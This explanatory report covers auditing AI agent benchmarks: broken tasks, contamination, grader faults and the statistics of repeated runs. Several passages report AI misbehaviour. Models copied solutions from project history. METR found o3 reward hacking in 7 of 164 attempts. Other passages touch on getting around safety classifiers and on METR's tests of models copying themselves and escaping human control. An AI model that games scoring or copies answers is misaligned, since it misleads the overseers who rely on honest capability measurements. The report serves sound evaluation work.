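When an agent repeatedly runs out of time on a task, the limit may be too tight for any reasonable solution, the agent may have chosen a wasteful method, or it may have been stuck and unable to finish in any amount of time. An evaluator can run the reference solution under the same limit, then repeat the agent's runs with twice the time. If the agent now finishes and passes, the limit was stopping it. If it runs out of time again, it was probably stuck. If the limit is meant to test efficiency, the task's instruction should state the limit.

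You et al. give each run ten hours. They count running out of time or memory as a failure by the agent, but they rerun any attempt that ends because a machine or model service failed. This rule is sensible if the task is feasible within its limits, but some tasks were not. In one run, the agent's numerical work was correct, but the program failed with an error because the task specified too large a grid. The reviewers classified this as a false failure.

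### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the largest test of these ideas on a programming benchmark, OpenAI ran its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults.

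| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

The pylint task belongs in the first row. An example of the second is a SymPy task about `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The developers fixed three problems with the function in one change, and their tests cover all three, but the task's description mentions only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

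The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which were ones that o3 had trouble with. The 82 defective tasks found in the audit are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined the other 362.

Those 362 tasks probably have fewer tests that reject correct work, since o3 passed them consistently. But they may have more tests that accept wrong work, because a weak test makes a task easy to pass. Some may also have hidden requirements that o3 met because it had seen the solutions in training.

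The audit also shows that a low pass rate alone doesn't justify removing a task. About 41% of the selected tasks had no serious fault, so o3's inconsistent results on them could reflect real limits in its ability. OpenAI didn't report whether tasks that o3 never passed were defective more often than tasks it passed occasionally, so the audit can't be used to test Anthropic's rule about zero pass rates.

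### Success on a nearly impossible task

An unexpected pass can reveal as much about a task as repeated failure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The reviewers may have underestimated what a model could infer from the surrounding code. The model may also have memorized the solutions in training, found them during the run or exploited weaknesses in the tests.

In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the training data contained information about the solution. This detail probably helped the model pass. But the model could have learned it from Django's public release notes, which a human programmer might also know, so this case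 doesn't show that the model had memorised the repair itself.

OpenAI's direct tests of recall are stronger evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each task, and had it question other models over 15 turns to see what they remembered. One judge model rated the information those models revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. People then reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published.

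Three models from different companies reproduced details of real repairs. Given part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote the new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the Django username task discussed in the first section. It produced the developers' repair with the correct line numbers, rather than the different repair proposed in the bug report.

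These examples prove that the models had seen some of the solutions. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall. A model that can recall a repair when asked also may not have relied on it during a particular run.

Land and Bikel found a similar sign in models that judge other models' answers. One such model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with the key on 78% of the questions that Land and Bikel's method had flagged as mislabelled, while similar models agreed on 38%. It may have seen the answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel note that it isn't possible to tell which from the responses alone.

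An agent can also find the solution while it works if its copy of the project includes later history. Epoch AI removes all history after the original bug report from its SWE-bench containers and blocks network access. An evaluator who sees a surprising pass can repeat the runs under those conditions. If the passes stop, the agent had probably been looking up the answer. If they continue, the agent may have remembered the solution, inferred it from the code or passed because the tests were weak.

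### The replacement benchmark

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro*, a newer benchmark from Scale AI (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 programming tasks from 41 software projects. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company then examined those 731 tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each one several times in its working environment before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In another, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark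 was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The gap of 49 tasks shows that whether a task counts as broken depends partly on the reviewers' standards. The two reviews also found different faults. The most common fault the engineers found was weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. They identified it in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so both totals probably miss some defects.

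The best pass rate also implies that models were passing many of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Only 482 tasks were not marked broken by the engineers, so the best model must have passed at least 105 that were. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the broken tasks it passed had a different main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading instruction, although some of these may also have had weak tests.

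A model can pass such a task by guessing the hidden requirement or, more easily, by copying the solution from the project's history. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models had copied solutions this way.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks. Weak tests were among the most common faults. One task required a website to let people register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task's tests wrongly expected an operator called "is not one of" to return false for a value that was not in the list.

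The audit quotes Claude's analysis of individual tasks, so its judgments have less support than the engineers' reviews. However, its random sample included tasks that agents usually pass, where weak tests are most likely to go unnoticed. This may explain why the audit found so many weak tests, while OpenAI's audit of tasks that o3 struggled with found mostly tests that were too strict or too broad.

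A commenter on the post, who had audited the whole benchmark, estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. The commenter reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply. Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to OpenAI's audit either.

### False failures in FrontierPhysics

Some false fails leave no unusual pattern. FrontierPhysics had its task writers examine all 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra, three per task, and had a team of physicists check their reports against the trajectories. They concluded that nine of the 143 failures were false. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

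On a FrontierPhysics task about optical tweezers, which hold particles in place with light, all three runs were false fails. The task's zero pass rate doesn't stand out, because most tasks in the benchmark had no passes in three runs. A zero pass rate is a much weaker sign of a defect on a benchmark this difficult, especially with so few runs.

Other false fails looked like ordinary variation. On a task about neutron stars, one run passed, one made real mistakes, and one lost credit because the instructions were ambiguous. On a task about lithium and graphene, two runs passed and the third failed because text-recognition software had dropped the minus sign from a correctly printed energy. Neither task's pass count looked suspicious, so the reviewers could find these errors only by reading the work.

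You et al. repaired the faulty tasks and re-ran or re-graded the affected runs. The new pass rate was 19.6%, close to the 20.2% they had reached by correcting the results by hand. They could not correct the other models' scores by hand because they had not examined those runs in the same detail. Their categories for failed runs include correct work that the grader rejected, but they have no separate category for wrong work that it accepted.

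### From a suspicious pattern to a confirmed defect

These audits suggest the following procedure.

1. Keep the trajectory and finished work from every run, along with the reason it ended. List the tasks that show any of the patterns above, using thresholds chosen in advance.
2. Add a random sample of the remaining tasks, and a random sample of passing runs from the whole benchmark.
3. Put the reference solution and some stored work through the grader repeatedly. Bercovich expects a sound grader to survive hundreds of repeats without a failure of its own. This step finds unstable tests and broken environments before anyone spends time on harder questions.
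4. Read the failed runs and group them by what went wrong. Compare the causes with what the task's author expected to be difficult. If every run fails for some unrelated reason, the task isn't testing what the author intended.
5. Ask people who could do the task themselves to judge the instruction and the disputed work. They should reach a first opinion before seeing any automated analysis, as the engineers did in the SWE-Bench Pro audit.
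6. Demonstrate the defect with an example. The evaluator needs a piece of correct work that fails, a piece of wrong work that passes, or proof that the environment makes the task impossible.
7. Repair the task or remove it for every agent. Run the reference solution again after a repair, because a fix can make the task impossible. Then re-grade the stored work, or repeat the runs if the instruction or environment has changed.

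*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every ranking should come with a record of such checks. The record would list the hidden requirements that tests assume and the results of checks for leaked solutions. It would also give a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks, so readers could see how much the faults had affected the first score.

Step 2 needs the sample of passing runs because an audit of failures alone can only raise the score. It corrects false fails but leaves false passes uncorrected. In the earlier example, an agent did correct work in 60% of runs, but its observed pass rate was 56% because false fails removed 6 points and false passes added 2. A perfect audit of the failures would restore the 6 points and leave the 2 in place, for a corrected score of 62%.

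Such an audit can make the score less accurate if the grader is more lenient. If the grader passed 30% of wrong work instead of 5%, the observed pass rate would be 66%. Correcting only the false fails would raise it to 72%, twice as far from the true rate of 60%.

Removing defective tasks instead of correcting the verdicts can cause the same bias. If an evaluator picks tasks to review because agents fail them, the evaluator removes mostly failures and keeps tasks that agents pass only because the tests are weak. Auditing only one agent's failures also gives that agent an advantage over its competitors.

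Checking a modest sample of passes is enough to detect a serious problem. If an evaluator checks 59 randomly chosen passes and finds them all correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agent's passes are false.

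## Errors that repeat in every run, and what correcting them changes

An error that affects every run in the same way changes the average score without adding spread between runs. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, but a fault in the grader makes 50 of those tasks impossible to pass. The average falls to 45%, and the standard deviation between runs falls from 2.24 points to 2.12 because the results on the 50 faulty tasks never vary. Ten runs would give a 95% interval of about 43.7% to 46.3% for these tasks, which excludes the agent's true rate of 50%.

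### Runs that the grader never scored

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist's published scores were 13 points lower than Tool-Calling's overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy.

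In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (November 2026), Liu showed that the τ-bench grader had scored only 51% of Generalist's runs, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's. τ-bench calculates a score only when the conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. Generalist finishes its work, sends one closing message and exits. Unless it has already transferred the customer, the simulator usually doesn't answer that message with the stop marker, so grading never starts and the run is recorded as a failure.

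Liu recovered the missing grades without running any agent. The stored logs contained the actions of each agent, so Liu repeated those actions in a copy of the environment and applied the benchmark's own grading rule. Generalist's pass rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap became a tie. (The two pass rates include Claude Opus 4, which HAL did not run in Tool-Calling.)

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every run graded |
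|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The correction shifts the comparison towards Generalist for every model, but it changes which scaffold scores higher only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each Generalist figure comes from one or two benchmark runs (40 to 82 results). With 41 results and a pass rate near 40%, the standard error is about 8 points, so the table can't show which scaffold suits a particular model.

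Readers could not have identified the cause from the published scores. HAL's ranking page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed o4-mini with high reasoning at 56% in one scaffold and 18% in the other, each from a single run, and both scores are plausible. Repeating the runs would not have corrected the 18% score, because the Generalist scaffold would have kept ending many of its conversations the same way.

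Even after correction, a run can pass when the agent did little for the customer. Most of Generalist's gain comes from tasks whose reference solution reads the database without changing it, and the grading rule passes any run on those tasks that leaves the database unchanged. Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule, so the comparison is still fair. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's pass rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but each of the 23 runs that now pass contains the required change. The results also include airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out because of known errors.

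Liu tested the method on runs that the grader had already scored. Replaying the agent's actions reproduced the recorded verdict for 97% of Tool-Calling's runs and 84% of Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist disagreements were runs that had originally passed but failed on replay, so the correction probably understates Generalist's performance. The scaffolds also have different step limits and present the airline's rules differently, so the tie applies only to the two scaffolds as built.

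### Grader actions in the agent's record

τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state of the database by carrying out the reference actions itself. It does this with the same function that the agent uses, and that function adds every action to one list. HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool call at all, yet the record displayed the complete correct sequence.

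This fault did not change the scores, but it made the records unreliable for anyone auditing tasks or training a model on them. Liu's first audit, published in September, missed 73 Generalist runs because it looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, and in those runs they appear in the middle. Liu later corrected the figures.

HAL's cost figures had a similar problem. When one piece of logging software wrapped another, both recorded the same model call, and HAL added the two costs together. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One row listed $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some rows, it also distorted cost comparisons between agents.

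### Re-grading old runs with a new grader

Maintainers improve their graders, so τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, provides a command that re-grades stored runs to keep old results comparable with new ones. Liu re-graded public files with four versions of the software and found that the command could itself change scores unexpectedly.

The best-documented correction was to the banking tasks. The maintainers warned that old and new banking scores were not comparable. Liu found no passes that became fails, but the correction still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

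An update to the airline tasks changed the success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning about comparing old and new scores. Re-grading 800 stored runs reversed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Individual models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

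In the telecom tasks, re-grading produced wrong scores. Some of the stored runs used a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The command detected this mode by checking for one exact agent name, but four files used a slightly different name, so it rebuilt their environment without the tools that normally belong to the customer. Each attempt to use those tools failed, but the command only printed warnings and still produced a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

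Liu reported the three HAL faults on September 3, 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all of them and added notices to the website. The airline page now describes the Generalist scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with the Tool-Calling scores. But the maintainers did not change the published scores or the stored records, and someone who had already downloaded the records would not see the notices. As of November 3, the developers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not yet replied to Liu's reports or adopted a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault.

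Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the audit can't show how common such faults are. Other leaderboards may have them too, because every interactive benchmark needs a rule for when a conversation is over, and each new scaffold may end it differently. In at least one similar case, reported in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fixed three configuration faults that had prevented some tasks from producing any score.

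### Repairing 28 of 89 tasks

Sometimes the tasks themselves need repair, unlike in the HAL case, where the benchmark's rules were sound enough to apply again. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark Anthropic used in its memory experiment. People and language models had reviewed its 89 tasks before release, yet users filed more than 50 defect reports within months. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks and released the repaired benchmark as Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026.

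| Defect | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| The instruction and the tests disagree | 16 (57%) |
| Outside software, services or web pages changed after release | 12 (43%) |
| The environment or its limits prevent valid work from finishing reliably | 8 (29%) |

Some tasks had several defects. In one, the agent has to make a database query faster. The tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which wasn't in the instruction. According to the release announcement from Terminal-Bench (2026), the tests also required a Spark SQL query, although the instruction specified PostgreSQL.

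The audit used three AI agents. The first collected the task files, records of earlier runs and reports from users. The second looked for a defect and drafted a repair. The third ran the reference solution and challenged the second agent's conclusion. People then decided what to change.

Measured against the final list of repairs, this workflow had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. It must therefore have flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. By this standard, it raised 15 false alarms and missed eight tasks. These figures probably overstate the workflow's accuracy, because it had helped to produce the list of repairs.

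A better test came from Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks. Its maintainers checked 34 randomly chosen tasks by hand, both flagged and unflagged by the workflow. They confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 flagged tasks and found faults the workflow had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave inconsistent results.

### Scores before and after the repairs

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. No agent moved by more than three places, but scores changed by up to 12 points. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives results for 14 of these agents, including the following.

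| Model | Scaffold | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 70.1% | +12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 63.8% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 73.3% | 79.1% | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 76.0% | 77.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminus 2 | 55.1% | 54.8% | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 57.8% | 66.1% | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Terminus 2 | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 |

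Even when the rank correlation is high, two agents can swap places, which matters to someone choosing between them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 5 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code on version 2.0, but about 6 points lower on version 2.1. GPT-5.3-Codex also overtook GPT-5.4, although a lead of less than 2 points could easily be luck.

The 28 repairs raised the agents' average score by about 4.2 points, and five tasks account for 3.4 of those points. Agents passed each of these five tasks in at most 15% of runs before the repairs and in more than half afterwards.

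In the same results, low pass rates pointed to some of the defective tasks but not all of them. Three tasks in version 2.0 had a pass rate of zero across all agents, and all three were defective. After the repairs, no task in the benchmark had a pass rate of zero. This supports Anthropic's advice to suspect tasks that strong agents never pass. But nine of the 28 defective tasks had pass rates above 50%, so a search limited to tasks with low pass rates would have missed them.

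A small change in a single task's pass rate is weak evidence about the effect of repairing that task. For three tasks, the maintainers changed only the reference solution, which agents never see. Pass rates on those tasks still fell by 5.0 to 6.7 points, probably because of chance or some other difference between the two sets of runs.

### Longer time limits

More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, although the two scaffolds ran different models. These figures exclude the about 27% of original runs that ended because of faults such as service interruptions.

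Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, but the extra time removed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the difference in standard scores therefore reflected Terminus 2's slower speed rather than lower ability. A user with a deadline may care about speed, but needs to know that the score includes it.

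A time limit can also affect the ranking. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, agents had three hours per task. With one hour, the model Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, because it needed relatively few steps to solve a task but took more than two minutes per step.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the earlier tasks with 74 harder ones in July 2026, and its maintainers revised it as version 4.0 the following month. They explain in the announcement that they first ran the tasks with generous resources, then chose limits that would not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

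The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the removed tasks were too easy to distinguish between current models, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved faults or did not work on every platform. Removing a task that all agents pass lowers every score, and removing one that they all refuse raises them, so comparing total scores across versions is a poor way to measure progress.

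The effect differed greatly between models. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 in the Terminal-Bench announcement and 44.5% on version 4.0 in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 34.4% to 37.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. Even if Fable 5 had failed all eight of the removed tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 37.9%. The rest of its gain must have come from the repairs, the larger limits or variation between runs.

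### More accurate or only easier

Scores can rise after a repair because correct work is now graded as correct, or only because the tasks have become easier. The strongest evidence of more accurate grading comes from tasks where only the tests changed. In two Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, agents had to write a single program that works in two programming languages. They passed in only 5% of runs, but after the maintainers corrected the tests, the pass rates rose to 80% and 67%. The instructions, environments and limits were the same, so agents had probably been writing similar programs before, which the old tests rejected.

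Some repairs made the benchmark stricter. On a task about fixing a document's layout, a broken build had left the grader without the correct version to compare against, so it passed wrong work. The repair reduced the pass rate from 53% to 37%. Agents that scored below 40% on version 2.0 also lost points overall, which suggests that the repairs didn't make the whole benchmark easier. This evidence is only modest, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents seldom solve.

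Other repairs did change what the agents had to do. A task about training an image classifier received new instructions and tests, along with more time, memory and processors, and its pass rate rose from 5% to 69%. The published results can't show how much each change contributed. The extra resources are justified if the reference solution could not finish reliably without them, but they may also let agents succeed with less efficient methods.

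When a task's instructions and tests conflict, the maintainer can change either. The Chinese AI company Z.ai, which had earlier repaired 11 of the same tasks, added the tests' requirements to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, arguing that the extra instructions would give away part of the answer. Z.ai's approach is better when the requirement is a real part of the job, such as keeping a database file unchanged. When the requirement is an arbitrary detail, correcting the test keeps the task as hard as its writer intended.

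Re-grading can separate the two explanations when only the grader has changed. An evaluator applies the old and new graders to the same stored work, and people then examine a sample of the verdicts that differ. Because the work is the same, an easier task can't explain the difference. Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced storing finished work for this purpose. Changes to instructions or resources require new runs, so the old and new scores measure slightly different things.

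Even a repaired benchmark can contain faults, as Zhang and colleagues' audit of Terminal-Bench 4.0 showed.

### Checks for silent faults

The graded fraction is the share of runs that reached the grader. If HAL had published Generalist's pass rate as "0.30, with 51% graded", readers would have known that the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.30, if all ungraded runs were failures, to 0.79, if all were successes. Evaluators rarely publish such counts. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters and Liu (2026) examined 50 popular projects for training and testing agents and found that none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its main scores. Changing only the reporting rules could move a score by as much as 20.9 points.

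Rerunning the reference solution after a benchmark's release can catch tasks that outside changes have broken. The Terminal-Bench maintainers run it automatically after every change and require it to earn full marks. They also require an agent that does nothing to score zero. Justin Bauer, a reviewer of the benchmark, writes in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that running reference solutions back to back and in parallel revealed failures that a single run had not.

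The reference solution needs to run through the same scaffold as the agents. Testing τ-bench's grader directly would not have revealed the problem with Generalist's results, because the fault was in how Generalist ended its conversations. A scripted agent that took the correct actions inside Generalist and then exited the way Generalist usually does would have scored zero on many tasks, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

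Evaluators should also report the exact version of the grader and tasks behind each score. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate how to treat old results. If the first number changes, evaluators must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can re-grade stored work, and if the third changes, the old scores still stand. The LessWrong forum post *every benchmark is broken* had earlier suggested rerunning only the tasks that changed. This saves money and prevents ordinary variation on the other tasks from looking like an effect of the repair.

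When maintainers re-grade old work, they should publish how many verdicts changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail, for each task and agent. Many more verdicts can change than the difference in the total shows, as happened with τ²-bench's airline tasks. Liu also recommends that re-grading stop with an error when too many replayed tool calls return different results from the originals. That rule could have stopped the telecom re-grade before it produced a score.

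Two further recommendations address the faults in HAL's records. The first is to label each action with the program that performed it, which would separate the grader's actions from the agent's. The second is to publish the ratio between the total logged cost and the cost of the outermost calls, which would reveal double counting. Liu designed these checks around faults the audit had already found, so nobody yet knows how many other kinds of fault they would catch.

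## What the spread of scores says about capability

A model can get the same low score in run after run and still be capable of a much higher one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a set of 100 tasks that imitate work over several days. They ran every task four times in each of four scaffolds. In Codex CLI, the model averaged 12.0 out of 100, and taking the best of the four runs on each task raised the figure only to 12.2. In OpenCode, the same model averaged 70.4.

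The 12.0 supports the narrow claim that Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI averages about 12 on these tasks. Repeated runs are the right evidence for this claim if the grader is sound and the conditions stay the same.

Runs in one set-up give only a lower limit on what a model could do with better tools, better instructions or more time, so claims about its best performance need other evidence. The OpenCode result shows that Kimi K2.7 can reach at least 70 on ClawMark, and a better scaffold might raise that score further.

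Claims about other tasks depend on how well the tested tasks represent them, and running the same tasks more times doesn't make them more representative. In the flight-delay experiment, for example, the programs' average gain shrank by two thirds on data from the following year.

### Best result or dependable result

People also disagree about what "capable" should mean. Some define a model's capability as the best result it can achieve, a view that pass@k reflects. For them, if a model breaks into a computer system on its hundredth attempt, the ninety-nine earlier failures matter little.

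On the other view, which is closer to pass^k, an agent is capable of a task only if it can do it dependably, just as someone who lands one plane in ten safely is not a capable pilot.

The choice of success rate can change the result greatly. METR summarises an agent's performance as a time horizon, the length of task that the agent has a given chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The same data give an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes.

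*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that an "80%" success rate has two reasonable meanings. It can mean the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR calculates, or the average success rate across all tasks of that length. The second figure is lower because very hard tasks pull the average down more than easy ones raise it.

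A developer checking for dangerous abilities needs to know the best result a determined user could get. This is harder to measure than a dependable success rate because nobody can try every scaffold and instruction.

### What repeated failure rules out

If an agent's success rate on a task is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

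p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 64 runs, the number OpenAI used in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, the bound is 4.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a pass.

An agent with a success rate at the 4.6% bound would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 64 attempts. Zero passes therefore provide little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many attempts as the evaluator did.

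The bound also assumes that the grader accepts the agent's correct work. If the grader passes only half of it, the bound on the true success rate doubles to about 9%. If the grader rejects every solution of the kind the agent produces, the failures give no bound. The runs must also be independent, and they aren't if the same broken tool stops them all.

Evaluators sometimes pool failures from several tasks. Ten failed runs on each of ten tasks limit the average success rate across those tasks to about 3%, but the agent could still have a 26% chance of passing one of them and no chance of passing the rest.

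For long tasks, an evaluator can learn more by testing the stages separately. Suppose a task has four stages, and an agent has a 30% chance of completing each one if the previous stage was done correctly. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and 64 full runs would more likely than not all fail. The evaluator could estimate the 30% rates with far fewer attempts by starting some runs from a correct version of each intermediate stage. Multiplying those estimates may overstate the agent's chance of completing the whole task, because its own intermediate work may be harder to build on than the correct versions.

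A run can also fail because a safety system stopped it. In *Accelerate Bench*, the model provider's safety classifiers stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs after flagging cybersecurity or biology content, and the benchmark scored them as zero. The paper reports a score of 59.4% with those zeros and 65.6% on the other 29. Counting the zeros is fair when measuring what a customer would get, but misleading when estimating what the model could do once someone had found a way around the classifiers.

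### Ruling out a dangerous ability

These limits matter most when a developer wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks and would need more hard ones.

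METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and focus on poorly chosen measures of success in an open-ended research task. It also drew on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A count of failed runs could not have supported this conclusion alone.

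Showing that an agent never succeeds at a task takes many more runs than showing that it doesn't succeed reliably. Five failures in ten runs are enough to rule out a 90% success rate, but even ten failures in ten runs don't rule out a 10% success rate.

A time horizon can support a stronger argument when the model fails many of the longer tasks. In November 2025, METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk improvement on earlier models, both for automating AI research and for copying itself and operating without human control. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. Even 350 minutes is far less than the weeks or months a major research project takes. The argument still depends on whether METR used a good scaffold and whether the software tasks are a fair guide to the dangerous work.

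METR had earlier been unable to set a confident upper limit on the capability of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, even though the model's measured performance was no better than that of the best public model at the time.

### What an occasional pass shows

A single pass in many attempts can be just as misleading as a long series of failures. Suppose a grader has a 1% chance of passing wrong work each time, independently of the other runs. An agent that never does the task correctly would have a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@100 would be

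1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

To keep false passes from raising pass@100 above 5%, the grader's false-pass rate would have to be below about 0.05%.

The effect of grading errors depends on how they are spread across tasks. If one task in 100 has a grader that accepts anything and the other graders are perfect, an agent that never solves a task would score 1% on both pass@1 and pass@100. False passes accumulate when each new attempt has another chance of being wrongly accepted, so high values of k need a more accurate grader than a single run does.

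Getting at least one pass in 100 runs is weak evidence that an agent has even a slight ability to do a task. If the grader passes 1% of incorrect work, an agent with no ability has a 63% chance of getting at least one pass, and an agent that does correct work 2% of the time has a 95% chance. Seeing at least one pass therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is the second kind rather than the first by only 1.5.

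When an agent passes only one run in 100, that run can still prove that the agent is sometimes able to do the task, provided that reading it shows the work is correct and the agent did not have access to the answer. The 99 failures help estimate how often the agent succeeds, but they can't disprove that it sometimes does.

### Reward hacking in METR's evaluations

Some false passes come from reward hacking, in which an agent deliberately or accidentally exploits a weakness in the scoring. *Identical Runs, Different Results* recounts that METR found reward hacking in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks when it evaluated OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Counting those seven attempts would have put o3's score well above expert performance.

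A few runs can have a large effect on the average score if the scale has no upper limit. For example, if an expert's result counts as 1, seven exploits that each scored 20 would add 0.85 to the average of 164 attempts.

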